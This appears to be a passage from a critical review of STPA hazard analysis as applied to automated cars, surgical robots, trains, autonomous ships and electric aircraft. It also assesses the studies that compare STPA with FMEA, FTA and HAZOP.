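Because of this finding, the analysts split Level 2 into systems that make sure the driver stays engaged and systems that allow foreseeable misuse. The five hazards ranged from ASIL B to ASIL D with an engaged driver, but all five were ASIL D with a disengaged driver and at Levels 3 to 5. Becker and colleagues regard a system that shuts down after a fault, with no backup means of steering, as generally suitable only at Level 1 and at Level 2 with an engaged driver. In other cases, it would need detailed analysis and validation first. The analysis covered a generic system, so there was no design to change, but a manufacturer could act on this advice directly.

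The 1,005 causes the team identified are less impressive than their number suggests. The team found them by applying a set of causal guide words to every component and connection in the diagram, so a diagram with more connections would have produced a higher total. External disturbances account for 312 and harmful interactions with other components for 289, so about 60% of the list concerns problems such as electromagnetic interference, vibration, moisture and chafed wires. Software errors account for 29, and faulty process models or calibrations for 27. Engineers need to know about problems like chafed wires, but they didn't need a theory of accidents that happen without component failures to find them.

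Because the assessment follows ISO 26262, the team left out perception failures not caused by an electronic malfunction, such as those due to poor lighting. This is a very large omission for a system that depends on seeing painted lines, and the team says that such hazards need an additional analysis. NHTSA later published one for lane centring and lane changing in a generic Level 3 highway system. It applies the concept of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that come from insufficient performance or specification rather than faults.

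NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) makes a small comparison between the STPA results and experience on the road. A review of recalls for model years 2002 to 2015 found none directly attributable to lane centring or lane keeping, and the crash databases had no code for such crashes. A search of owners' complaints produced 12 relevant ones. In the largest group, the system was unavailable or did not intervene when needed. Where a complaint gave a cause, it was usually a software algorithm error, a category that makes up 3% of the causes in the STPA. Twelve complaints from owners guessing at what went wrong are weak evidence, and the STPA lists possible causes without estimating how often each would occur. Still, a manufacturer that divided its effort evenly among the 1,005 entries would devote very little of it to software.

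NHTSA published nearly all the working tables, so outsiders can check them. For the function of switching off at the driver's request, the HAZOP table classes "does not deactivate" as hazardous and "stuck in activated mode" as not hazardous, though the two seem the same for a driver who has just pressed the button. An error like this is easy to make in 153 rows and can easily be corrected once somebody notices it. The Continental paper prints only examples from its lists, so outsiders cannot check them in this way.

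### Six requirements from an expert

Almost no one compares an STPA of an automated car with an independent list of what it should have found. *Missing no Interaction* (Abdulkhaleq, Baumeister and colleagues, 2018), again by authors from Stuttgart and Continental, makes this comparison for Cruising Chauffeur, a Continental system that drives on highways while the driver does something else, possibly for a long time. The analysis covers only lane changes, to keep the work manageable.

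In the control structure, the automated system sends lane-change requests to the motion controller. The team found 12 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, and derived 41 safety requirements. In one unsafe control action, the system requests a lane change when the target lane has no gap, because its process model wrongly includes a gap there.

Separately, a safety expert had brainstormed requirements for hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions, which the authors call "safety in use". Six of these requirements concerned lane changes, and the team found matches in the STPA for three of them.

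Two of the requirements without a match are that the car must watch for motorcycles overtaking along the line between two lanes, and that it must not change lanes while it is handing control back to the driver. In terms of the taxi's context table, each is a missing variable. "Is there a gap in the target lane?" does not cover a motorcycle that is in neither lane, and no question about the state of the road covers a handover. The handover is the more awkward omission, because STPA's supporters recommend the method partly for analysing coordination between people and automation.

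A stricter judge might have counted fewer than three matches out of six. In one match, the expert had written that the car must not block the corridor that drivers form to let emergency vehicles through a traffic jam. The corresponding STPA requirement is that the system must not request a lane change when traffic and road conditions do not allow it. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could implement such an abstract requirement in a reasonable way and never think of the special case.

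The STPA also identified things the expert had missed. One of its requirements was that road markings be visible and of good quality, which a car maker cannot control. But discussing it led the team to a new requirement, that the car should not cross a lane marking it has temporarily stopped detecting, because the marking might be a solid line. The team also realised that a car's sideways movement during a lane change might disturb the sensors that detect other traffic.

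The team attributes the misses to having analysed only two traffic situations, while the expert had imagined a different one for almost every requirement. They suggest listing and analysing more situations, either before the STPA starts or while looking for causes. That would probably help, but the result would then depend on how well somebody brainstorms the situations, and brainstorming was the informal approach that the team had hoped to improve on. They also found that at the most detailed level of the analysis, the great majority of requirements concerned malfunctioning components rather than safety in use.

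One expert and six requirements on one manoeuvre are not enough to show how much STPA usually misses, and the expert's list was incomplete too. But the comparison rules out the strong reading of the paper's title and gives a practical reason to use both approaches.

### When the driving software is one trained model

Continental's cars have separate parts for sensing, planning and acting. In end-to-end driving, developers train the whole chain together, from sensor data to a path or a steering command. A monolithic end-to-end system is a single network with no engineer-specified internal divisions. A modular one has distinct parts for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, connected by explicit interfaces, but developers still train them all together.

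*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to modular trained models, using the Level 3 highway function Navigate on Autopilot as its case. An ordinary control structure would show the whole trained model as one box that sends commands to the steering and brakes. The paper's diagram shows the modules inside the model and extends back in time to cover five stages: gathering information, preparing data, training, verification and deployment.

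The taxi company's diagram also included its managers and data collectors, but Kou's team takes the idea much further. The team treats a developer's choice of training scenes as a control action, which is unsafe if it leaves out motorway junctions where vehicles weave across each other, or tunnel entrances where the light changes abruptly. During verification, it is unsafe to approve a trajectory that conflicts with dense traffic. After deployment, it is unsafe to let the car leave its operational design domain without asking the driver to take over.

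The team lists four losses, including traffic violations and the erosion of users' trust, along with six hazards and 14 representative unsafe control actions. In one causal chain, the perception module detects road debris poorly, which could bring the car too close to an obstacle. The team gives three possible causes: the training data may contain too few small objects, annotators may have labelled the images badly, or the network's architecture may be unsuited to small objects. They respond with a dedicated dataset, labelling standards and a network that extracts features at several scales.

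The suggestions are sensible, but Kou and colleagues ran no experiment to find out which of the causes applied. They also do not specify how small an object the car must detect, or from how far away, so a tester could not tell whether the improved network was good enough. They designed monitors for the car's motion, perception and trajectory, with responses ranging from asking the driver to take over to shutting the system down, but they report no trial of these monitors on a road or in a simulator.

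The paper claims that an analysis confined to the operating vehicle would have missed most of its 14 unsafe control actions. This is plausible for the actions that occur during data collection and training, but the paper does not include such an analysis for comparison. Some entries are also not control actions in any useful sense. "Inaccurate prediction of other vehicles' lane-change intentions" describes a module performing badly, yet the paper lists it under commands given at the wrong time. STPA's four categories help an analyst because they apply to a controller's decisions, so they help much less when the problem is a module's accuracy.

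Only the half of this extension that covers data, training and verification applies to a monolithic network, because such a network has no labelled modules to put in the diagram. Even in a modular system, joint training may change what passes between the modules, so engineers would have to check that the module labelled "prediction" still performs prediction.

### From a loss scenario to a test

STPA's results can be used more directly in testing. In *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System*, Khastgir (2021) reports interviews with verification specialists in six countries, who wanted tests of how automated systems fail as well as how they work. His group at the University of Warwick derives such tests from loss scenarios and calls the approach hazard-based testing. The thesis *Testing automated driving systems to calibrate drivers’ trust* extends STPA in the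 same way, to teach drivers what a system cannot do. For software, *An automatic safety-based test case generation approach based on systems-theoretic process analysis* presents a way to generate the test cases automatically.

The clearest published example of tracing a hazard to a test is in Chen and colleagues' *A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, another Warwick study. It analyses a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the controls and steps in if the automation fails. The hazard is that the car is going too fast when it enters an area with a lower speed limit. The unsafe control action is that the safety driver does not brake, although the ADS is off.

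The analysts ask what the driver would have to believe for not braking to make sense. He thinks the ADS is on and will slow the car, because a light on the display indicates that it is on. The light could be wrong, so the testers reproduce this fault by adding code to the display software that turns the light on while the ADS is off. The car approaches a 30 mph sign at 50 mph, with the fault active from the start. No other vehicle follows closely, because worry about a rear-end collision might by itself make the driver hesitate to brake.

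A test of this kind needs a fault to inject, a context in which the fault is dangerous, and a criterion for passing. Chen's team takes the fault from the causal factor and the context from the unsafe control action. Both steps are convincing. An engineer who started from the display requirements would probably test whether the light comes on when it should, but might never test a driver with a light that gives a false indication.

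The pass criteria are more doubtful. The driver passes if he does not believe that the ADS is on, does not believe that it will slow the car, and does not believe the display. Testers cannot observe beliefs, but they could measure the car's speed at the sign. If the test starts 50 metres away, as in the published example, the driver has 2.2 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing, and he would have to brake at about 3.2 metres per second squared for the whole distance to reach 30 mph in time. It also seems unreasonable to require a driver to distrust the only indicator he has. If drivers fail this test, the sensible conclusion is that the car needs a second, independent signal that the automation is off, such as a sound or a change in the feel of the wheel.

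The method produced 635 test scenarios for the prototype, of which 276 concern the brake pedal and 124 the steering wheel. The Warwick team used such scenarios on real roads and in simulation, and they recommend regular psychological counselling for safety drivers so that the tests don't affect their everyday driving. The analysis shows that the false light is worth testing, but the team reports no results, including whether the light misled any driver.

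Chen and colleagues describe their scenarios as the "smart miles" among the 11 billion that, on one estimate, an automated vehicle would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. The comparison confuses two kinds of evidence. Driving billions of miles measures how often a vehicle crashes in ordinary use. Injecting a fault shows what happens when the fault is present, but testers cannot turn 635 passes into a crash rate without knowing how often it is present. The scenarios are valuable for finding problems that billions of ordinary miles might never include, but they do not replace any definite number of those miles.

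### Why the totals do not measure thoroughness

Authors tend to put their totals in the abstract, where they look like results. Side by side, they mostly show how differently people count:

| System | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Causes or scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 car at Continental | 176 | 27 | 129 |
| Generic lane centring | 5 | 48 | 1,005 |
| Lane changes in Cruising Chauffeur | 12 | 14 | No total given |
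| End-to-end highway driving | 6 | 14, a selection | 20, for six of the actions |

The analysis of an entire driverless car lists 35 times as many hazards as the analysis of lane centring, but only about an eighth as many causes. These counts are not comparable, because the driverless-car team included causes in its list of hazards and the lane-centring team counted each type of disturbance separately for each wire. They therefore don't show that lane centring has more ways to go wrong than a whole car.

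Finding out how thorough an analysis was requires comparing it with a list of problems from another source, as the lane-change team did with its expert. Independence matters here because several of these researchers had a stake in the result. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were developing software to support STPA, and the teams at Jilin and Warwick were presenting extensions of their own. Such interests are normal in engineering research and give no reason to doubt the hazards they found, but they are a reason to have someone else look for hazards they missed.

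The best evidence of missed hazards would come from vehicles in service. A company could date and seal its STPA before launch, then check every crash, near miss and recall against it. Each would fall into one of three groups: the analysts had foreseen the scenario but the remedy failed, they had foreseen it but nobody acted, or they had not thought of it. None of these teams followed a vehicle into service this way. Suppliers also have little reason to publish the dangerous flaws they corrected during development, so the analyses may have changed designs at Continental or elsewhere even though no changes were reported.

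## Published analyses of surgical robots, ships, aircraft and trains

Teams that analyse cars rarely publish the results of testing their findings. Researchers studying a surgical robot, however, took causes they had identified with STPA, reproduced them in a working machine and recorded what happened. The analysts of trains, ships and aircraft worked only on paper, but they dealt with problems that are more pressing there than in cars, such as machines controlled by several organisations at once and machines that cannot escape danger by stopping.

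### Corrupting a surgical robot's data

RAVEN II is an open-source robot for research on telesurgery, in which a surgeon at a console controls instruments remotely. The console sends the surgeon's hand-control and foot-pedal inputs over a network to the robot's control software, which turns them into motor commands. A separate small computer, a programmable logic controller (PLC), operates the brakes. The software and the PLC each track whether the robot is in emergency stop, initialising, ready with the pedal up, or ready with the pedal down. The surgeon can move the arms only with the pedal down. The software also sends the PLC a steady pulse. If the software detects a motor command above the safe limit, it stops the pulse and the PLC puts the robot into emergency stop.

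In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen, Leveson and colleagues (2015) defined three hazards for a telesurgical robot: its arms or instruments might move to the wrong place, or at the wrong speed or time; they might collide or come under stress; or the robot might become unavailable or unresponsive during an operation. An emergency stop is the robot's main defence against the first two hazards, but it can itself be dangerous because it can cause the third.

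Two controllers, the software and the PLC, act on the same pair of arms, so the team looked for contexts in which their states differ. If the software is in its pedal-up state while the PLC is in its pedal-down state, the brakes are off when they should be on, and the arms may move. In the reverse case, the brakes hold the arms while the surgeon is commanding them to move.

The team then used fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting a system's code or data to see how it responds. Testers often choose the places to corrupt at random, but the team took them from the STPA. Each cause in the analysis pointed to a software function, a variable to change and a condition for changing it. The team simulated 45 scenarios in 2,146 runs while the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement.

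When the testers held the current commands to the joints constant, both arms jumped so abruptly that their cables broke, and each cable took almost an hour to repair. When they intermittently set the software's estimate of motor velocity to zero during initialisation, an instrument overshot its starting position and hit the floor of the surgical field. Another fault made the software read the PLC's state as "emergency stop" while the PLC was running normally. The software then stopped and no longer sent the pulse, which caused the PLC to stop too.

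The safety mechanisms handled many of the faults. Of 23 scenarios with corrupted console inputs or control calculations, 6 led to unintended movement, a collision or broken cables. The check on motor commands caught 9, another 3 had no effect, and 4 left the robot hung in a stopped state. These published counts add up to 22, not 23. Alemzadeh and colleagues class the four hangs as having no potential for harm, which seems to conflict with their own third hazard. The robot was less well protected against faults in communication between the software and the hardware. In 17 such scenarios, it typically failed to start, stopped or no longer responded, and no safety mechanism dealt with the problem.

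For a designer, the most useful finding is that RAVEN's PLC could command the brakes without receiving any feedback that they had engaged. The original specification required the PLC to monitor the motors and brakes, but the team found no such monitoring in the robot at the time.

The 2,146 runs provide less evidence than their number suggests. Most of the injected faults had no visible effect, or crashed the system before it could log one, so the team relied on 368 injections whose results they collected by hand. They also repeated the most destructive injections only a few times, to avoid damaging the robot. A more basic limit is that fault injection works by corrupting something. It is a good way to test how a design copes with a loose cable or a bad data packet, but it can't directly test a scenario in which every value is correct and the requirement is wrong. STPA's supporters care most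 about that kind of scenario.

Alemzadeh and colleagues also compared their scenarios with incident reports on the da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot, from a US Food and Drug Administration database. In a 2011 report, a surgeon did not have full control of a pair of forceps and the patient had a small bleed. In a 2012 report, the surgeon lost control of the robot's arms about three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas, restarting did not clear the error, and the surgical team converted to open surgery. The reports confirm that such failures happen in operating theatres, but they are not an independent check on the analysis, because the researchers had reviewed almost 1,500 reports from the same database before they defined the hazards.

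### A high-speed train that partly drives itself

The Tokaido Shinkansen carries about 432,000 passengers a day between Tokyo and Osaka, and its operator, Central Japan Railway, plans to introduce semi-automatic trains from about 2028. Suzuki's MIT thesis, *Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation (STO)* (2025), analysed the plan. Thomas supervised the thesis, and the railway helped to fund it. Suzuki reconstructed the design from public information and filled the gaps with assumptions, so some of the scenarios may be impossible on the actual trains.

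A driver stays in the cab, but a new system called Automatic Train Operation (ATO) accelerates and brakes the train to keep it on schedule. An older system, Automatic Train Control (ATC), applies the brakes whenever the train is about to exceed its speed limit, and the driver cannot switch it off. The operation control centre is above the driver and both systems in the control structure. It can send a speed limit to the ATC as a signal, or tell the driver by radio if there is no time to set one. At stations, an attendant on the platform gives the driver permission to leave. The driver also takes over the doors from the conductor, so two people now handle a departure that used to involve three.

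Two of Suzuki's six hazards concern departures: the train moves while someone is trapped in its door, or while someone is standing between the train and the platform doors. The line's accident record justifies this attention. Its only recorded fatal accident involved a passenger caught in a door as the train left, and no passenger on board has died in a train accident on the line since it opened in 1964.

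In one scenario, a small child is standing in that gap, and the attendant can't see the child directly or on the monitor. A sensor detects the child and sends an alert, but attendants have grown used to checking such alerts by eye and pay little attention when they see nobody, so the attendant gives permission to depart. Suzuki proposes that the attendant should have to clear the alert at a terminal before giving permission, and that training should include cases in which only the sensor reacts.

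Railway engineers already knew about this hazard. IEC 62267, an international standard for automated urban railways, lists it and recommends safeguards that include monitoring the gap. The STPA adds an explanation of how a working sensor could still fail to protect anyone. The proposed remedy is only partial, because an attendant who still sees nobody may clear the alert out of habit. A camera aimed low into the gap would deal more directly with the reason the child went unseen.

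In another scenario, the control centre learns of an obstruction and tells the driver by radio to slow to 70 km/h at once. It then discovers another problem further along the line and sets a speed limit there by signal. The driver sees the new limit on the cab monitor, mistakes it for the electronic version of the spoken order, and stops slowing the train by hand, so the train passes through the obstructed section too fast. Every message was correct and arrived, but the driver could not tell from the display which hazard the limit was for. Suzuki recommends that the centre follow each spoken limit with a signal for the same section, so that the ATC enforces it.

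The new automation can also remove feedback that nobody designed into the system. A driver who repeatedly has to brake harder than usual to stop at a platform will suspect worn brakes and report them. The ATO would brake harder without raising an alert as long as the train stopped in the right place, so the wear would go unnoticed until the brakes were too weak and the train overran the platform. The thesis proposes comparing expected with actual braking effort and warning maintenance staff when they diverge.

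Suzuki found 59 unsafe control actions among 20 commands and worked out 11 detailed scenarios. Suzuki argues that failure-based methods often miss scenarios like these, but the thesis does not include an FTA or FMEA of the same railway to test this.

### Ships without a crew

Wróbel, Krata and Montewka (2019), in *Preliminary Results of a System-theoretic Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships' Safety*, had even less of a design to work with. They assembled the control structure of a fully autonomous merchant ship from published descriptions of research projects and consulted experts who worked on such projects. The ship navigates without an operator on shore directly controlling it.

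Their list has 23 entries. Several, such as "vessel runs aground", would be losses rather than hazards in the STPA handbook's terms. The more interesting entries involve duties that a crew performs without anyone having to specify them. For example, the ship may injure people who are on board unintentionally or illegally, or it may fail to detect a distress situation. A developer who thinks of the crew only as people who steer and maintain the ship could easily omit these hazards.

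Wróbel and colleagues sorted possible remedies into those for people, software and hardware, and rated how uncertain the knowledge behind each was. Knowledge was most uncertain for the software remedies, whereas the hardware would be much the same as on today's ships. Many of the remedies concerned people on shore, because designers, fleet managers and remote supervisors still influence an uncrewed ship. Wróbel and colleagues call their results incomplete because they come from an idealised model.

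A Korean study, *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (2025), uses a newer framework, the code for autonomous ships that the International Maritime Organization was drafting. The draft code calls the limits of a single function or system its "operational design domain" and the limits of the whole ship its "operational envelope". A ship is in a degraded state when a function has gone outside its limits but the ship can still operate safely. If the ship leaves its envelope, it must enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance.

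The control structure includes the ship's automation, a remote operator in a control centre, the companies that manage the ship and the centre, and the government authorities of the flag state (where the ship is registered) and of the port and coastal states whose waters it uses. The study lists 10 hazards, 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. In one unsafe control action, the ship does not activate its backup propulsion when the main propulsion fails. In one matching scenario the ship drifts into heavy traffic, and in the other it drifts towards shallow water.

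Those two scenarios describe what happens after the backup fails to start, but not why it fails. Perhaps a sensor still indicated that the main engine was turning, or the automation and the remote operator each left the decision to the other. The study acknowledges that STPA can miss events that fall outside the control structure and the hazards that the analysts start with.

None of these counts shows which problem is most pressing. In *A risk assessment of an autonomous navigation system*, Laakso, Chaal and Valdez Banda (2025) addressed this for a ship navigation system under development. They combined STPA with a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how the probabilities of connected events affect one another, to compute risk levels for loss events and assess possible remedies. The necessary probabilities are hard to obtain for ships with so little operating history.

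### Electric aircraft between two airfields

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the operation of an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and carries four to six people. The aircraft has a pilot on board and is not a robot. The team, from the University of Warwick, treated it as a black box and analysed the organisations around it, using a flight from London Heliport to Silverstone Aerodrome as the example. The UK Department for Transport funded the work.

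The team drew five separate control structures, for regulatory preparation, preparation on the day, take-off, cruise and landing. The controllers and what they control differ between these structures. The regulator appears only in the first, where it licenses airfields and categorises flights. During take-off, an air traffic controller clears the aircraft to continue, and during the cruise the destination airfield can tell the aircraft to wait outside restricted airspace.

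In one unsafe control action, the air traffic controller clears the aircraft for a height or route that conflicts with other traffic. This could happen if another aircraft has deviated from its flight plan and neither the controller nor the pilot knows. The team requires a system that alerts the controller when an aircraft's position, height or speed is not as expected. In another case, the destination airfield tells the aircraft to wait only after the airspace has become congested, because it learned of the congestion late.

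The analysis produced 317 unsafe control actions, too many to examine in equal depth, so the team ranked them and wrote scenarios for 110. This produced 124 distinct high-priority requirements. Experts compared these with existing aviation rules and procedures and classed 56 as gaps, 27 of which also affect helicopters flying today. This result is more concrete than a list of hazards because a regulator can decide whether to close each gap.

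The gaps vary a great deal in value, however. An engineer could build and test the alert for aircraft that leave their flight plan. To close other gaps, the regulator would have to train its staff adequately or review a team's performance periodically, which anyone could recommend without a control diagram. In some reviews, one person spoke for a whole organisation. Elizebeth and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a broader range of reviewers would have given a more complete view.

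### Shared control and late information

All of these machines have more than one controller, so each design needs a rule for which one takes priority. A rule that is right in one situation can be wrong in another. When the Shinkansen stops at a station, the automatic train operation (ATO) system and the driver can both brake, and the train applies the stronger of the two commands, so the driver's braking does not switch the ATO off. Between stations, the driver's braking should switch it off. In one of Suzuki's scenarios, the station rule stays active by mistake after departure. The driver brakes lightly to take control, then releases the brake to let the train coast, and the train accelerates because the ATO is still on.

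That scenario is also a failed handover, since the driver thinks he has control when he doesn't. The opposite can happen on the approach to a station, when the driver waits for the train to brake but the automatic stopping function has failed to activate. The system gives no warning, because the function is normally off for most of the journey, and the driver reacts too late. Becker and colleagues found much the same problem in lane centring, which can leave neither the car nor the driver steering. A remote operator on shore has a harder task than either driver, because she has to take over a ship whose equipment is already degraded and has only the information she gets from its sensors over the communication link. The Korean study lists loss of situational awareness and delayed commands among the main risks.

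The acceptable delay depends on the speed of the process. RAVEN's software has to complete its calculations within a millisecond. One of Alemzadeh and colleagues' tools for injecting faults paused the program briefly, and the pauses alone made the instruments vibrate and move, so the team had to use a different tool for that part of the software. A Shinkansen at its top speed of 285 km/h covers about 790 metres during a ten-second radio call. Airspace congestion builds up more slowly, but the requirement in the Silverstone example, that the airfield shall check its feedback systems automatically every "x" seconds, still needs a figure for x. Even then, such a check may only confirm that the equipment is running. A time stamp would show the controller how old the data is, as it would for the remote assistant's video in the taxi example.

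Authority is most divided at sea. The draft maritime code gives people on board priority over remote operators and makes a designated master ultimately responsible for the ship in every mode, but it doesn't ensure that the master has the information or time to act. Different companies may manage the ship and the control centre, and the ship may be registered in one country, controlled from a second and sailing through the waters of a third. Belgium has proposed certifying the ship and its control centre as a single system. This makes sense under STPA, because neither can be shown to be safe without the other.

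### Whether there is a safe way to stop

The largest difference between these machines is what they can do when something goes wrong. Suzuki observes that a component failure on a railway generally makes the train stop, whereas an aircraft has to manage the failure and keep flying. Each machine has some equivalent of stopping, and each equivalent has contexts in which it is dangerous:

| Machine | Nearest thing to a safe stop | When it is dangerous |
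|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Stays at the kerb or pulls over | An emergency vehicle needs the space |
| Surgical robot | Brakes hold the arms still | The instruments are inside a patient |
| High-speed train | Halts on the track | There is a fire on board and the train is in a tunnel or on a bridge |
| Merchant ship | Shuts down propulsion and drifts | Shallow water or other ships are near |
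| Electric aircraft | Waits in the air or lands | The battery is low or the landing site is not clear |

Stopping a surgical robot often leaves the surgical team with further problems. In an earlier review of incident reports, Alemzadeh's team found 536 system errors during robotic operations. In 488 of these cases, the surgical team had to restart the robot, switch to another surgical method or postpone the operation, and 61.5% of the 488 involved a switch of method. Surgeons can switch methods because they are skilled at operating without the robot, but instruments that have stopped inside a patient may be difficult to remove safely because the surgeon cannot feel what the instruments are touching.

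One hazard on the Shinkansen is that the train does not stop where passengers can get out safely. In 2015 a man set fire to a train on the line, and the driver chose a stopping place that made evacuation easier. Suzuki's thesis describes how automation might interfere with such a choice. In its scenario, the driver learns of a violent attack on board and decides to continue to the next station and stop there, although no stop was scheduled. The automatic train operation (ATO) system keeps to the timetable, and the train runs through the station before the control centre has finished setting up the stop. The thesis suggests a button that alerts the centre and gives the driver control of the train.

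An analyst should therefore treat "stop" like any other command and look for the contexts in which it is unsafe. RAVEN's PLC applies the brakes when a signal is lost, which suits a robot whose surgeon can take over by hand. A ship that shut down its engine when it lost its link might drift aground, and an aircraft that cut its motors would crash. Their designers need a second controller that can carry on, and must then analyse how it takes over, what information it has at that moment and whether the fault that disabled the first controller has also affected it. In Elizebeth and colleagues' analysis, the pilot is the second controller. The analysis assumes no autonomous flight and leaves the effects of automating flight to future work.

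## Comparisons with older hazard-analysis methods

Advocates of STPA claim that it finds hazards that FMEA, FTA and HAZOP miss. To test this, researchers have to apply STPA and at least one of these methods to the same system and compare the results. Few have done so under controlled conditions.

### Twenty-one students and three methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart use FTA, FMEA and STPA to look for software safety requirements. Sixteen were master's students and five were finishing bachelor's degrees. Only five of the 21 had any background in safety analysis.

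The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and TCAS, the aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. Each group analysed a system only once, so it could not reuse what it had learned about that system. For each task, the group had two hours of training in the method, then two hours to do the analysis and agree on a list of requirements.

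| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 minutes |

STPA was more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021) and FTA (p = 0.001), and both differences were statistically significant. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally effective.) STPA also took significantly longer than either method. The students rated it more applicable to software than FMEA, but their ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly between the three methods.

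Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of true items found. Nobody knows how many true requirements these systems have, so the researchers divided each method's count by the total that all three methods reported. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, so either a requirement that two groups found was counted twice in the total, or no two groups found the same requirement, which is hard to believe. The column therefore shows which method produced the longest lists. It doesn't show whether STPA found anything that the other methods missed, and it has no penalty for wrong or irrelevant requirements.

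The second column comes closer to measuring breadth, but the researchers took their list of types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which probably favoured STPA. Even so, STPA's lead over FMEA on this measure is small.

Working time also explains part of the result. On average, STPA's share of the requirements was 36% larger than FMEA's, but the groups using STPA worked 23% longer. They also used nearly all of their two hours, so they might have found more requirements without the time limit.

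Because each group produced one joint list, the experiment gave only nine results, three for each method, and the p-values depend on those nine. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent professionals. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners write longer lists of requirements with STPA, but it provides little evidence about what experienced engineers would overlook.

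### One braking system, two analysts

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a much closer result from a case study of a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an imminent crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had applied STPA to the system in an earlier study. A second researcher, who had not seen those results, applied FMEA using the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about equally long.

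STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21. The first researcher matched the two lists and the second checked the matches. They reported 13 hazards in common, 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. They did no statistical test, which would have meant little with one analyst per method. They concluded that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other, since neither found every hazard.

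Some of the differences favor STPA. STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for messages that arrive late or not at all. Of the hazards that only STPA found, 18% involved interactions between components, compared with none of those that only FMEA found. STPA also identified unnecessary braking, which has no match in the FMEA.

But the study counts against the claim that FMEA cannot find software problems, because software was involved in five of the eight hazards that only FMEA found. In one of these, the brake actuator fails to switch from automatic to manual braking, perhaps because of a defect in how the software handles events. This hazard had a risk score of 80, the highest in the FMEA. It is also a failed transfer of control between a machine and a person, so an STPA should have found it.

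Becker and colleagues similarly found that HAZOP and STPA produced nearly the same vehicle-level hazards for lane centring. However, the same team applied both methods, so the two lists were not independent.

Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more clearly, and Sulaman and colleagues describe several. For a Japanese cargo spacecraft, STPA identified all the causes in the fault trees that had supported the spacecraft's certification, plus others involving software and system design. For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. But Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in developing STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In both the spacecraft and aircraft cases, STPA was also applied after the older analysis. A second analysis often finds something new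 whatever the method, and no second fault-tree team re-examined the designs for comparison.

Sun and Li (2021) extended the comparison to four methods in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, which applied them to automatic emergency braking. The added method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is used to find how ordinary variations in the way people and machines work can combine to cause harm. Sun and Li evaluated the methods with a model of how users come to accept new technology, and they discussed combining the methods. This kind of evaluation can help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but acceptance is not evidence that a method finds more hazards.

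### Why a longer list may not be a better one

Suppose that team A finds 20 hazards in a system, team B finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. Together they have 35. A has 5 that B missed, and B has 15 that A missed. B's list is 50% longer, but whether B covered the system better depends on what its 15 extra entries are. If everything on A's list is real and distinct, and so are the 15 shared entries, there are several possibilities:

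| B's 15 extra entries | Real, distinct hazards found by A | Real, distinct hazards found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 separate hazards | 20 | 30 |
| 5 hazards, each split into three | 20 | 20 |
| 3 hazards and 12 false alarms | 20 | 18 |

Even if all 15 are separate hazards, B still missed 5. If one of the missed hazards is the car failing to brake for pedestrians, and B's extra entries all concern scratched paint, A's shorter list is more useful.

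The number of hazards in Sulaman and colleagues' lists depends on how finely the analyst splits them. Their STPA has three entries for engine torque that is not reduced, one each for a missing signal to change gear, to limit air and fuel, and to switch off the engine. It has another three for unwanted braking. Combining each group into one entry would reduce the total from 22 hazards to 18.

The researchers' summary says that only STPA found 9 of the entries, but their table of matches shows 11, because 11 STPA entries correspond to 13 FMEA entries. Merging the two groups would also reduce this 11 to 7, fewer than FMEA's 8, although the FMEA list may contain entries that could be merged as well. The wording of the entries can therefore change which method appears to have found more.

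The other difficulty is that nobody knows the total number of hazards. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake from two catches, and their arithmetic can be applied here. B found 15 of A's 20 hazards, or 75%. If B also found 75% of all the hazards there are, its 30 imply a total of 40:

*N = (20 × 30) / 15 = 40*

The teams found 35 between them, so about 5 would be on neither list. For the collision avoidance system, the same formula, applied to counts from the table of matches, gives 38 hazards, compared with the 30 that the two analysts found.

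These estimates are probably too low. The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two teams' findings are independent. But obvious hazards tend to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total. Two analysts who work from the same documents will also tend to miss whatever the documents leave out.

### How far analysts agree

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) had four analysts each apply a different method to the same hypothetical job. They compared each analyst's results with a benchmark analysis, counting the benchmark risks found and the false alarms. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms, and it performed best overall. But only one person used each method, and STPA's analyst may simply have been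 the best of the four. If two people using the same method produce very different lists, a comparison like this may mostly measure the analysts. The other three methods were also systems-based, so the study doesn't show how STPA compares with FMEA or FTA.

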